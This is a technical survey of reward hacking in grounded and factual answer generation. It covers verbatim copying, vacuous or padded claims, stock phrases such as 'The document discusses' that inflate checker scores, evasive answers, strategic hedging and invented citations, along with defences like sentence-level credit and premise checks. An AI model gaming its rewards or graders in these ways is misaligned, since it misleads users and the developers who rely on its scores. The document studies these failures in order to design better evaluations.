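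A correctness reward does not discourage copying either. In *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models*, Aly, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on its own answers after a checker had filtered them for correct content and good citations. They then compared it with pasting in all the retrieved passages. On ASQA, the pasted text had higher citation recall (98.2% against 84.1%), higher citation precision (98.7% against 83.8%) and more of the expected answers (50.6% against 39.9%). It was also much less fluent and about nine times as long. A model rewarded only on those first three measures would do best by pasting. Starting from well-written answers and limiting how far training can change the model may prevent this.

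Human raters scored the trained model's citations much higher than those of a model trained on only four examples, but found its answers to explanatory questions less informative (3.3 out of 5 against 4.1). Aly and colleagues attribute this to poor search results, since their model kept to the passages even when these contained little useful information. They also found that using the same checker for both filtering and final grading inflated scores. Used this way, a checker that was less accurate on a separate benchmark produced a citation score eight points higher.

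The more recent *DR Tulu* gives verbatim copying to maximise citation precision as an example of reward hacking that its training method can suppress. During training, a language model compares the sampled answers to each question and writes new grading criteria, including negative ones for bad behaviour it finds. The system discards any criterion on which all the answers score the same. A rule against copying can therefore work while only some of the answers contain copied text, but if they all did, they would all score the same on that rule and the system would drop it.

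Two other studies found that training on a rubric can make answers worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training for medical consultations raised coverage of the listed criteria by five points but lowered appropriateness by 28. When judge models compared answers without the rubric, one preferred the untrained model's answers about two times in three, and another preferred them nearly every time. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a stronger grader did not prevent this kind of failure, because the rubric rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised wordiness, irrelevance and factual drift. Neither result concerns copying, but they suggest that the form of the score affects which shortcut a model learns, because lengthening an answer raises a count of points covered, while shortening it can raise the share of supported sentences.

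Pham and colleagues note that an ordinary support reward already produces copied text for readers who want quotations. But in their own results, plain GRPO on Qwen3.5-9B lost two-fifths of the expected answers, which makes that reward a poor choice. Long and colleagues had more success when they deliberately trained models to copy. They filtered candidate answers for support, copying, relevance to the question and fluency, then had a language model rank the remaining answers by how serious their errors were. A useful quoting system needs criteria beyond support as much as a reasoning system does.

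### Crediting only authored sentences

Pham and colleagues' alternative is Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), which keeps GRPO but scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- **Copy test:** less than half of its words lie inside five-word matches with the passages.
- **Vacuity test:** the checker does not accept it when given the question in place of the passages.
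- **Support test:** the checker accepts it when given the passages.

The vacuity test catches sentences like "A song was released." If the question is about when a song came out, the checker can accept that sentence without any passage, so that acceptance is not evidence that the model used the sources. The test needs one extra call to the checker for each authored sentence. The method uses no reference answers and no additional model.

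A sentence that passes all three tests earns an amount that depends on the checker's probability *p* that the passages support it:

credit = 1 − ln *p* / ln κ

Here κ is the checker's threshold, set at 0.5. The credit is 0 at the threshold, rises to 0.26 at a probability of 0.6, 0.58 at 0.75 and 0.85 at 0.9, and reaches 1 at a probability of 1. Under a yes-or-no credit, a sentence that barely passed would get as much as one with a probability near 1.

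ASC then compares each sentence's credit with the average sentence credit across all the answers in the group. The earlier example with two answers shows the difference, assuming the checker is certain about every supported sentence.

| Sentence | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under ASC |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1, two supported authored sentences | +1 | +0.71 each |
| Answer 1, copied sentence | +1 | −1.41 |
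| Answer 2, two supported authored sentences | −1 | +0.71 each |
| Answer 2, unsupported sentence | −1 | −1.41 |

Four of the six sentences earn a credit of 1 and two earn 0, so the average is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47. Training makes all four good sentences more likely, wherever they appear. A copied, vacuous or unsupported sentence always has the lowest advantage in its group, and Pham and colleagues prove that this reward never makes such a sentence more likely. The guarantee depends on the tests, though, because a bad sentence that passes all three earns the same credit as a good one.

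### Results on four models and five datasets

Each of the four models was trained on 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth, then answered questions from five datasets, three of which it had not seen in training, for a total of 20 combinations of model and dataset. A 31-billion-parameter model judged the errors, and a small checker counted the supported authored sentences. Neither was used in training, which avoids the inflated scores that Aly and colleagues found.

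The figures below are simple averages over the 20 combinations. The sentence reward scores each sentence for support but has no copy test, vacuity test or graded credit. All four trained versions used the KL penalty.

| Training | Support score | Errors in authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 13.6% | 1.6 | 34% | 5% |
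| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.7% | 9.0% | 1.4 | 35% | 19% |
| Copy penalty | 90.2% | 9.1% | 1.5 | 15% | 31% |
| Sentence reward | 92.2% | 8.3% | 1.6 | 39% | 6% |
| ASC | 90.6% | 8.8% | 2.3 | 24% | 1% |

A developer who chose among these models by support score would rank ASC third out of four. ASC reduced the error rate about as much as the other methods did. Its median reduction was 38%, against 31% to 36% for the others, and the sentence reward did slightly better on a simple average. ASC stood out for how much the models wrote. The number of supported authored sentences rose in all 20 combinations, with a median increase of 46%.

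Pham and colleagues count a method as taking a shortcut if copying, vacuous sentences or refusals rose by more than three percentage points, or if answers lost more than 15% of their length. ASC never did, but the other methods did in 55 of 60 cases. In the remaining five, their error rates were never significantly lower than ASC's, and ASC wrote significantly more supported sentences. ASC also reduced the unsupported share of all sentences, copied ones included, in 18 of the 20 combinations. It also copied less, so copying cannot explain the gain. The faithfulness curve for summaries was designed to rule out the same explanation.

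Two annotators checked the error rate without the judge model. For each of 250 explanatory questions, they read one authored sentence from the untrained Llama-3.1-8B and one from the ASC version, without knowing which was which. They found 33.2% of the untrained model's sentences unsupported, compared with 24.8% of the ASC version's. This reduction of about a quarter is a real improvement, but smaller than the 38% measured with the judge model for the same model and dataset. With only 250 questions, sampling error could account for much of the difference between the two estimates.

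Readers comparing whole answers may hardly notice the difference. ASC's answers won 51.0% of comparisons with the untrained model's under one judge model and 49.1% under another, counting each tie as half a win. Human annotators preferred ASC in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model in 12, and called the rest ties. If they had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight. They favored ASC more strongly over GRPO with a KL penalty, by 28 pairs to 14. The safest conclusion is that ASC made the answers more reliable without making them less useful, which none of the other methods clearly achieved.

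To test the parts of ASC, Pham and colleagues removed them one at a time on Qwen3.5-9B. Without the copy test, the average copy share rose from 22% to 33%, more than the untrained model's. Without the vacuity test, the share of vacuous sentences rose from 13% to 19%, and the error rate on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists, doubled from 3.7% to 7.5%. When every sentence received the advantage of its whole answer, the model wrote more but made more errors on four of the five datasets.

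The evidence for the graded credit is weaker. Replacing it with a yes-or-no credit raised the error rate by 0.3 to 0.7 points, but two runs of the full method on the same model differed by up to 1.1 points on a single dataset. Run-to-run variation also limits the main comparison, since each competing method had only one training run per model. ASC had two or three runs on the Qwen models, and every run reduced errors on every dataset.

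ASC has a clear drawback when the sources do not contain the answer. A refusal usually earns no credit, so the trained models almost stopped refusing. In 85% of the cases where the untrained models refused, the judge model found that the passages did not answer the question. The trained models answered most of the questions that the untrained models had been right to decline. In 181 comparisons between these answers and the refusals, the answers won only 32% of the time. The reward therefore needs a separate way to credit justified refusals.

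### Why a paraphrase earns as much as an inference

ASC, like copy share, treats all uncopied text alike. The paraphrase "In 2024 the plant released 300 tonnes of sulphur dioxide" shares no run of five words with Source A, so it counts as authored. If the checker scores both this sentence and "Emissions per unit fell by a quarter" as certainly supported, each gets a credit of 1. The model gets no extra credit for doing the division, which carries a greater risk of error.

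The graded credit can even discourage a correct conclusion. Suppose a group contains three paraphrases, which the checker gives a probability of 0.99 each, and the conclusion about emissions per unit, which it gives 0.7. The paraphrases earn 0.99 each and the conclusion earns 0.49. The average is 0.86, so the conclusion gets a negative advantage of −1.7 and becomes less likely, even though it passed all three tests. Under a yes-or-no credit, all four sentences would earn 1, and training would not make any of them more or less likely.

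The probabilities in this example are invented, but the checker does accept sentences less often when they differ more from the source. It also divides long passages into chunks and uses the highest probability from any one chunk. A conclusion that needs several premises together could therefore fail because they are in different chunks. The prompt for the answers adds to the problem by restricting the model to information "stated in the passages". A model that followed this literally would not report a change in emissions per unit.

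Pham and colleagues' example answers mostly reword their sources. When asked what Linux is, the ASC model wrote that it is "very similar to UNIX", where the passage had "very much like UNIX". When asked about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, it correctly distinguished winnings from the state's own lottery, which California does not tax, from winnings elsewhere, which it does. The untrained model's answer began with the claim that California does not tax lottery winnings at all. But the ASC answer also described how the lottery pays out its jackpots, which was irrelevant to the question. None of the three tests requires a sentence to be relevant, but a separate relevance reward could fill that gap.

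Pham and colleagues checked whether ASC had learned to copy just below the limit, and it had not. Of its authored sentences, 9.2% had a copy share of 40% to 50%, compared with 11.3% for the untrained models, and near-copies became less common in 17 of the 20 combinations. But by another measure of word overlap, the median similarity between an authored sentence and the nearest passage sentence was 0.42 for both ASC and the untrained models. This gives no sign of more reasoning, though it doesn't rule it out, because a conclusion can reuse many of its source's words.

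The experiment did not count inferred claims, but the saved answers would be enough to do so. Annotators could label a sample of supported authored sentences from before and after training as paraphrases or inferences, then check whether the extra 46% includes any conclusions not stated in the sources.

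## Catching hedged, trivial and evasive answers

A model can raise its support score without copying anything, because it decides how many claims to make. Suppose an answer has *F* supported claims out of *T*, and the model adds one more that will pass with probability *p*. The expected score changes by

(*p* − *F*/*T*) / (*T* + 1)

Adding a claim raises an answer's expected score whenever that claim is more likely to be judged supported than the answer's average claim, whether or not the reader needs it. Dropping a claim that is less likely than average to be judged supported also raises the expected score, even if that claim is what the reader asked for.

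### Five ways to raise the ratio

The invented sources about the bridge state that it opened in 1931, that Ada Holm designed it, that it is 420 metres long, and that the river floods most springs. Suppose a reader asks who designed the bridge, when it opened, how long it is and how much traffic it carries. A model replies: "Ada Holm designed the bridge. It opened in 1931. It is 420 metres long. It carries 9,000 cars a day." Three of the four claims have support, so the answer scores 75%. Each of these changes would raise the score:

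| Change | New answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Say less | "The bridge opened in 1931." | 1 of 1 |
| Say the obvious | The full answer, plus "The bridge has a length" and "Somebody designed the bridge" | 5 of 6 |
| Repeat a safe fact | The full answer, plus "Holm was its designer" and "The bridge is Holm's design" | 5 of 6 |
| Change the subject | "The river floods most springs." | 1 of 1 |
| Decline | "The passages do not contain enough information." | 1 of 1, if the checker accepts it |

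The two padded answers still contain the invented traffic figure. The other three drop it but also drop at least two facts the reader asked for. A grader can catch padding from the answer's claims alone, but catching an omission also requires knowing what the answer should have contained.

### Counting only informative, distinct claims

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied how padding can inflate scores for factual precision, the share of a text's claims that a reference such as Wikipedia supports. FActScore, a widely used measure, splits a biography into short claims and checks each one separately. The paper describes two main ways a model can inflate its score. It can state facts so vague that they are almost certain to be true, or it can keep rephrasing the facts it is surest of. A biography that repeated "Biden is a human" ten times would get a perfect score.

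Their filter, Core, selects which claims to count before the checker sees them. Each claim gets a weight for how informative it is, and Core keeps the set with the highest total weight in which no claim entails another. A minimum share of the kept claims must also follow from the sentences they came from, in case the splitting step distorted them. The weight of a claim *c* is

*w*(*c*) = min<sub>*h*</sub> [−log *P*(*c* | *h*)]

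where *h* runs over a list of statements that hold for nearly any subject of the same kind, such as "this person exists" or "this person breathes". A trained model estimates the probability. If a claim has a probability of 0.99 given one of those statements, its weight is at most 0.01, using natural logarithms. If its highest probability given any of them is 0.05, its weight is 3. In the experiments, Core also excluded any claim that the list entailed. A further option sets the weight to zero if the claim's sentence is irrelevant to the question, which would deal with changes of subject.

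In the bridge example, "Somebody designed the bridge" follows from "Ada Holm designed the bridge", so Core would keep only the more informative of the two. It would remove the rephrased versions for the same reason, and both padded answers would again score 3 of 4.

To test the filter, Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and the much older and weaker GPT-2 to write bad biographies, some full of obvious statements and others full of repetition.

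| Writer and style | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, obvious statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious statements | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without the filter, GPT-2 scored 28 points higher by stating the obvious than Mistral did with ordinary biographies. Repeating a fact did not work for GPT-2, probably because a model has to know at least one fact about a person to repeat it.

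The filter also lowers the scores of ordinary answers. The drop was less than six points in five of six comparisons across measures and subjects, but in the sixth, on medical questions, scores fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. No human labels show whether the claims that lost credit deserved it.

Core could also discard some inferences. "The plant's emissions fell by a quarter" follows from the copied sentence that gives 400 and 300 tonnes, so Core could count only one of the two. It would probably keep the copied sentence, because exact tonnages are harder to guess than a round percentage. "Emissions per unit fell by a quarter" is less likely to be discarded, because it combines both sources and so neither copied sentence entails it alone.

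### Stock phrases that raise a checker's score

Filtering claims helps only if the checker judges them correctly. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested whether sentences with no content could raise summaries' scores on six automatic measures. They chose the phrase "the document discusses" after looking for word pairs that were unusually common in each measure's highest-scoring summaries. They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary entails information in the document.

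On four of the six measures, including *MiniCheck*, phrases such as "The document discusses" scored more than 0.2 higher on their own than the real summaries they replaced, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its factual errors did. In one example, chosen because the effect was large, *MiniCheck* gave a score of 0.005 to the claim that water exhibits "structural memory". Adding "The document discusses" after the claim raised the score to 0.49, just below a threshold of 0.5.

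Copied text had a similar effect. When Ramprasad and Wallace added random sentences from the source to a summary without fixing its errors, the summary's score on most of the measures rose at least as much as it did after a real correction.

Splitting the answer into sentences before grading would stop a stock phrase from raising the score of the claim next to it, but the phrase would then count as a separate claim and would probably pass. GPT-4o-mini, prompted to judge consistency directly, hardly reacted to the phrases, but it sometimes relied on prior knowledge instead of the source. When the source had been altered to contradict a well-known fact, it scored the true but unsupported summary above the supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for unaltered sources.

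### Weighting claims by importance

An answer can still lack the key fact after its padding is removed. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) measured how well different scores detect a missing or false key fact. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions and then make two altered versions of each answer, one without the most important fact and one with that fact falsified. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, for example, the version without the key fact describes his leadership and resistance but never mentions the Apache.

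Their set of measures, VITAL, has a language model label each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, regardless of whether it is true. Precision then covers only the vital claims. For recall, a model draws up a list of points from reference documents and marks which ones are vital, and the score is the share of those that the answer contains. These are the results for questions with a single answer:

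| Measure | Original answer | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, all claims (FActScore) | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision, vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Recall, all reference points | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Recall, vital reference points | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

Weighting claims by importance made precision much better at detecting a false key fact, but barely helped it detect a missing one, because an omitted fact leaves no claim to weight. Recall on the vital points fell by nearly half when the key fact was missing, so a developer who wants to catch omissions needs a list of what the answer should contain.

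Such lists are still crude. Wanner and colleagues also tried flagging every answer that missed any vital point. On single-answer questions, this check flagged 68% of the answers with the key fact removed, but also 54% of the originals. On open-ended requests, such as "Tell me about George Washington", it flagged 91% of the altered answers and 87% of the originals. GPT-4o wrote, altered, labelled and graded the answers, so its judgment of what is important affects every step of the test.

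A list of points taken from source documents may also contain only what those documents state. For the question of whether the plant's production became cleaner, the list might include the emissions and output figures but not the fall in emissions per unit, so the copied answer would have perfect recall. To prevent this, someone would need to work out the conclusion and add it to the list.

### Training on precision, detail and relevance

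In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) studied how training on such scores changes a model. They taught Llama-3.1-8B to reason before writing long answers to factual questions. A tool called VeriScore extracted the checkable claims from each answer and compared them with Google Search results, so "supported" here means supported by a web search. The model cited nothing and had no passages to copy, so the results concern trivial and irrelevant answers rather than parroting.

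The first step was ordinary fine-tuning. For each of about 3,000 questions, the model wrote ten answers and was then trained on the most precise one. Average precision on six sets of test questions rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, partly because the model said less. The number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

Next, they used DPO on pairs of answers with a large gap in precision but nearly equal length. Precision reached 67.8% and the number of supported claims recovered to 25.7. Matching the lengths kept the answers detailed but did not keep them helpful, as GPT-4o preferred them to the original model's answers only 37.8% of the time.

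For reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues used GRPO with a reward made of three terms:

*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ × [1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0]

The first term rewards precision, the second detail and the third relevance and general quality. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. Changing λ and μ gave these results, where the win rate is again GPT-4o's preference over the original model:

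| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

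The model trained on precision and detail had the highest precision and the lowest win rate. It had learned to add general statements that were true but barely relevant to the question. In an early experiment, someone asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many facts about immigration law. Almost every claim would pass a fact check, but the reader would learn only Wildes's profession.

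The relevance term largely fixed this. Winning the comparison added 0.1 to the reward, as much as about ten percentage points of precision. Training with the term lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by 11 points, compared with training on precision alone. Weighting detail more heavily brought the irrelevant material back, even with the relevance term.

The number of supported claims rose even when the reward was precision alone, so training on a ratio does not always shorten answers. The "+ 1" in the first term may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also lowers the scores of very short answers. An answer with one supported claim out of one scores 0.5, while an answer with 30 out of 30 scores 0.97. The original model's average answer, with 23.5 supported claims out of 45.6, would also score about 0.5, so the model could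 gain little by giving only one safe fact. Pham and colleagues' support reward had no such adjustment, and it led one of their models to write much shorter answers. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so this explanation is untested.

Small differences in the table may be chance. At λ = 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, which seems too little to explain the whole gap between the runs with and without the detail term. No people checked the answers, and versions of VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the final precision figures, although with different underlying models. The effect of the relevance term is more convincing because it was measured with GPT-4o, which was not used in training.

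### Rejecting evasive answers before scoring

When a reward adds up several terms, a model can make up for poor relevance with high precision. An eligibility check prevents this by giving no credit to an answer that doesn't address the request. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known example, a benchmark called FACTS Grounding. Each of its 1,719 requests comes with a document and an instruction to answer only from it. In the evaluation Google DeepMind (2024) describes, a quality judge reads the answer before a grounding judge does. An answer that fails the quality check counts as inaccurate, even if the document supports every word.

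In one illustration, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and gets the answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The financial report supports this sentence, but the user already knew revenue had fallen and learns nothing about why.

In the first version of the benchmark, which used three language models as judges, disqualifying evasive answers lowered scores by 1% to 5% and swapped the top two models. Gemini 1.5 Flash dropped from 85.8% to 82.9%, falling behind an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash at 83.6%. The check would probably matter more for a model that had learned to be vague by training against the grounding judge.

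The check is also lenient. An answer fails only if all three judges reject it, because Jacovi and colleagues wanted to remove only the worst answers. On 450 labelled answers, the judges' false negative rates ranged from 63% to 81%. These false negatives are presumably evasive answers that a judge let through, since the check disqualifies so few answers.

The grounding step also favors short answers, because a single unsupported claim makes the whole answer inaccurate. If each claim independently had a 98% chance of being supported, an answer with ten claims would pass 82% of the time and one with 30 claims only 55%. Disclaimers don't add to this risk. The prompt for two of the three judges lists them, along with greetings and opinions, as sentences that need no support.

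The current version, FACTS Grounding v2, keeps the same requests but uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9%, GPT-5 69.6%, the newer Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1% and OpenAI's o3 36.2%. These scores are not comparable with those from the first version because the new judges are stricter.

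The judges also make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared their verdicts with human ratings of 320 answers, about a fifth of which were inaccurate. Their figures imply that GPT-5 caught about two-thirds of the inaccurate answers but also rejected 27% of the accurate ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught about half and rejected 17%. A difference of a few points between two models could therefore come from how these judges score a particular style of writing.

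FACTS Grounding does little to test whether a model can draw conclusions, because the people who wrote the requests avoided any that needed mathematical or logical reasoning. They also made sure that each one could be answered from the document, so every refusal in this benchmark is evasive. Treating every refusal as evasive would be unfair to a search assistant whose sources often lack the answer.

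### Scores that reward guessing or invented citations

A developer could discourage refusals by grading answers on accuracy alone, but this encourages guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and a refusal earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than a refusal. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) says that Kalai and colleagues used this kind of argument in 2025 to explain why language models keep stating false things. In their account, standard training and evaluation reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance.

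In the FACTS results on questions that require a web search, the choice of score changes which of two models leads. Claude 4.5 Sonnet declined 22.2% of the questions and was right on 89.7% of those it attempted. Gemini 3 Pro declined 4.4% and was right on 87.6% of its attempts. Claude leads if the score covers only attempted questions, but Gemini leads by 83.8% to 69.8% if a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

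A developer can control this trade-off by penalizing wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *k* points and a refusal scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of 3 points, that threshold is 75%. The developer can choose *k* to match the harm a wrong answer would do, so it should be higher for medical doses than for film trivia.

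A score that counts citations without checking them could encourage models to invent sources, which is worse than guessing. Naboulsi asked twelve open models 900 questions about US case law, scientific papers and medicine, without giving them a search tool. Three were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other nine were later versions of those models that had been trained to follow instructions. A third of the questions have no correct citation.

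Asking instruction-trained models for at least two citations raised the estimated share of answers containing an invented citation from 34% to 74%. Asking for a long answer without mentioning citations raised it to 45%, so length explains only part of the increase. The gap between the two requests was 13 points under the checking process fixed in advance and 28 points after that process was corrected. The share fell among the base models, partly because they seldom cited anything, but a fourth base model, added later, invented more citations when asked for them.

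Naboulsi also trained a simple judge on surface features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and journals looked. It never checked whether the cited works existed. The judge preferred an instruction-trained model's answer to its base model's 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, nearly all the comparisons were ties, so the judge was rewarding the number of citations rather than how scholarly they looked.

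Naboulsi's answer to whether fake citations are a form of reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". If reward were the cause, fabrication should have risen most steeply on questions about real but obscure works, where a model is likely to bluff, but it did not. Instruction-following could also explain the result, since a model told to give two citations may produce two whether or not it can recall any real ones. Settling the question would require an experiment that changes the reward during training. The measurements are also rough, since the automatic checking process was about 72% accurate on a sample labelled by one person.

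Citation recall and precision are better protected against invented sources, because the checker reads the cited text and an invented source has none. Invented sources are a greater risk with scores that involve less checking and with hurried readers, who may take a row of citations as evidence of support.

### Calibrated doubt and hedging for the score

Hedging words such as "may" and "possibly" are harder to deal with than short answers and refusals, because they are often justified. A hedge weakens a claim, and a source that supports the strong version also supports the weak one. If a consistent checker passes "Emissions fell by a quarter", it should also pass "Emissions may have fallen by a quarter". Adding "may" would therefore never lose credit, and it could gain credit when the plain claim would have failed.

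None of the experiments above isolates this effect. The obvious statements that Jiang and colleagues studied were vague but expressed no doubt, and neither did the stock phrases in the 2024 test. FACTS reports a "hedging rate" for its search questions, but it counts answers that make no attempt. Checkers might even penalise hedges. Ramprasad and Wallace found that *MiniCheck* often gave a sentence a lower score when it was reworded with a negation, even if its meaning was the same. It would be easy to test the effect of hedging directly by adding "may" or "some evidence suggests" to claims that people have already labelled and comparing how many pass before and after.

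The checker's instructions should also specify how to interpret a hedged claim. "The plant may have fitted better filters" could mean that the sources give some reason to think so, or only that nothing rules it out. Under the "according to" test it should fail, because neither source mentions filters. A checker that accepted the looser meaning would have to pass almost any guess containing "may". The sentence might still be useful to a reader, so a grader could label it as speculation and leave it out of the support score.

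Doubt is calibrated when its strength matches the chance of being wrong. If a model marks a set of claims as "probably" true and about three-quarters of them turn out to be true, a reader can rely on that word. Hedging for the score has no such link to the evidence. To tell them apart, a developer could ask the same question with several versions of a source:

| What Source A states about 2024 | Calibrated answer | Hedge for the score |
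|---|---|---|
| The plant emitted 300 tonnes | "Emissions fell by a quarter." | "Emissions may have fallen." |
| The plant emitted 300 tonnes, a provisional figure | "Emissions fell by about a quarter, but the 2024 figure is provisional." | "Emissions may have fallen." |
| No figure for 2024 | "The sources give no figure for 2024, so they cannot show a change." | "Emissions may have fallen." |

Unlike a hedge, a calibrated answer changes with the evidence. It also includes a reason for doubt, which a checker can compare with the source. A model earns no credit for calling a figure provisional if the source presents it as final.

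Refusals need the same treatment. A developer can pair each question with one set of passages that answers it and another that does not, then reward the model for answering in the first case and declining in the second. Both cases are necessary, as Pham and colleagues' trained models show. One method led a model to refuse most questions, and another nearly eliminated justified refusals. For inferred claims, the two sets should differ by a single premise. The answer "The sources do not say whether production became cleaner" is right when the model lacks Source B, but evasive when it has both sources, because the reader could then work it out from the figures.

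## Scoring a new conclusion by its premises

A checker that judges "Emissions per unit fell by a quarter" in one step has to find four figures, read them correctly and do the arithmetic. If it rejects the sentence, nobody can tell which of these steps failed. Checking the premises separately from the inference makes each judgement simpler. It also lets a grader credit a conclusion that looks nothing like its sources.

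### Groundedness and validity

Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, distinguish two properties that a single verdict combines. A reasoning step is grounded if it agrees with the information supplied, and valid if it follows from the steps before it. Their example is the false step "Albert Einstein died in 1965". If the source says he died in 1955, the step is ungrounded. If earlier steps give only his birth in 1879 and his age at death, 76, the step is invalid because 1879 plus 76 is 1955.

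An answer about the plant can fail in either way, or in both:

| Premises in the answer | Conclusion about emissions per unit | Premises grounded | Conclusion valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tonnes, then 300, with flat output | Fell by a quarter | Yes | Yes |
| 400 tonnes, then 300, with flat output | Fell by a third | Yes | No |
| 400 tonnes, then 200, with flat output | Fell by half | No | Yes |
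| 400 tonnes, then 200, with flat output | Fell by a quarter | No | No |

The last answer misreads a figure and gets the arithmetic wrong, but still reaches the correct conclusion. A grader that checked only the conclusion would give it full marks. This is common on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark of mathematical solutions in which the rate of invalid reasoning behind correct answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level questions.

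They also warn that an evaluator tuned for one property may not work for the other. A checker that finds facts in a passage well could still judge deductions poorly, so a developer needs to know its error rate on each task.

### A test for an inferred claim

The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the answer into single claims.
2. Separate the premises, which cite a source for a fact, from the conclusions, which cite premises.
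3. Check each premise against its own source.
4. Show the checker only the premises and ask whether they entail the conclusion.

For the plant, this gives four premises: emissions of 400 tonnes in 2023 and 300 in 2024, both from Source A, and output of 100,000 units in each year, from Source B. A checker can compare each premise with a single source. This is the easiest kind of check, though checkers still make mistakes on it. Checking the conclusion then takes only arithmetic.

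So far the procedure removes the penalty for reasoning but adds no reward. The reasoned answer scores 5 of 5 and an answer with only the four copied figures scores 4 of 4. To give extra credit for the conclusion, the grader has to establish that it is new. A claim counts as a new inference if it meets four conditions:

- **Joint entailment:** the cited premises together entail the claim.
- **No single source:** the premises from any one source do not entail it.
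- **Not in the question:** the question alone does not entail it.
- **No spare premises:** removing any premise breaks the entailment.

If *P* is the set of cited premises, *P*<sub>*j*</sub> the premises from source *j*, *q* the question and *c* the claim, with ⊨ for "entails", the conditions are

*P* ⊨ *c*;  *P*<sub>*j*</sub> ⊭ *c* for every *j*;  *q* ⊭ *c*;  *P* without *p* ⊭ *c* for every *p* in *P*

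The joint entailment condition excludes bad arithmetic, the single-source condition excludes copies and paraphrases, and the question condition excludes vacuous sentences. The removal condition, which resembles the one SelfCite uses to score citations, stops a model from attaching irrelevant premises to make a claim look like a synthesis.

| What the checker sees | Does "Emissions per unit fell by a quarter" follow? |
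|---|---|
| All four premises | Yes, from 4 kilograms to 3 |
| The two emissions figures | No, output may have fallen as well |
| The two output figures | No |
| "Did production become cleaner?" | No |
| Any three of the four premises | No, the rate for one year is missing |

The conclusion passes. With *k* premises from *m* sources, the test takes *k* + *m* + 2 calls to the checker, which is eight here. Verifying the premises takes four more. A small checker could make these calls with little compute, but every extra call is another chance of error. If each of the eight verdicts were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a sound inference would pass all eight only 66% of the time.

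### Where the test gives the wrong verdict

"Emissions fell and output was flat" only joins two restatements, but it meets every condition because neither source entails both halves and removing any figure breaks the entailment. The grader therefore has to split the sentence before scoring it. Each half then follows from one source and earns no extra credit. A useful rule is to keep splitting as long as each part would still follow from a single source. "Emissions per unit fell by a quarter" can't be split this way, because it implies nothing about emissions alone or output alone.

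The test also gives no credit for some real deductions. "The plant's emissions fell by a quarter" requires a subtraction and a division, but Source A entails it on its own. A developer could instead apply the single-source condition to individual premises, since neither 400 nor 300 alone entails the fall. But Source A gives both figures in one sentence, so the result would depend on how finely the grader divides the text.

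Extra evidence can also make a claim fail. Suppose a Source C repeats the plant's output figures and the answer cites all three sources. Removing one of Source B's figures no longer breaks the entailment, so the claim fails even though it is better documented. An easy fix is to credit a claim if any subset of its cited premises passes.

Conclusions that are only probable are harder to score, because a test based on entailment gives them no credit however strong the evidence is. "The plant fitted better filters" would fail even if another source reported that the plant had ordered filters in January 2024, because ordering filters does not entail fitting them. Many conclusions in medicine, history and policy are likewise only probable.

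Even a plain "yes" to the reader's question fails, because the sources cover only sulphur dioxide and some other pollutant may have increased. The answer would pass if it stated its assumption: "If cleaner means less sulphur dioxide per unit, production became cleaner." The reader could then see what the conclusion depends on.

### When a failed check means a missing citation

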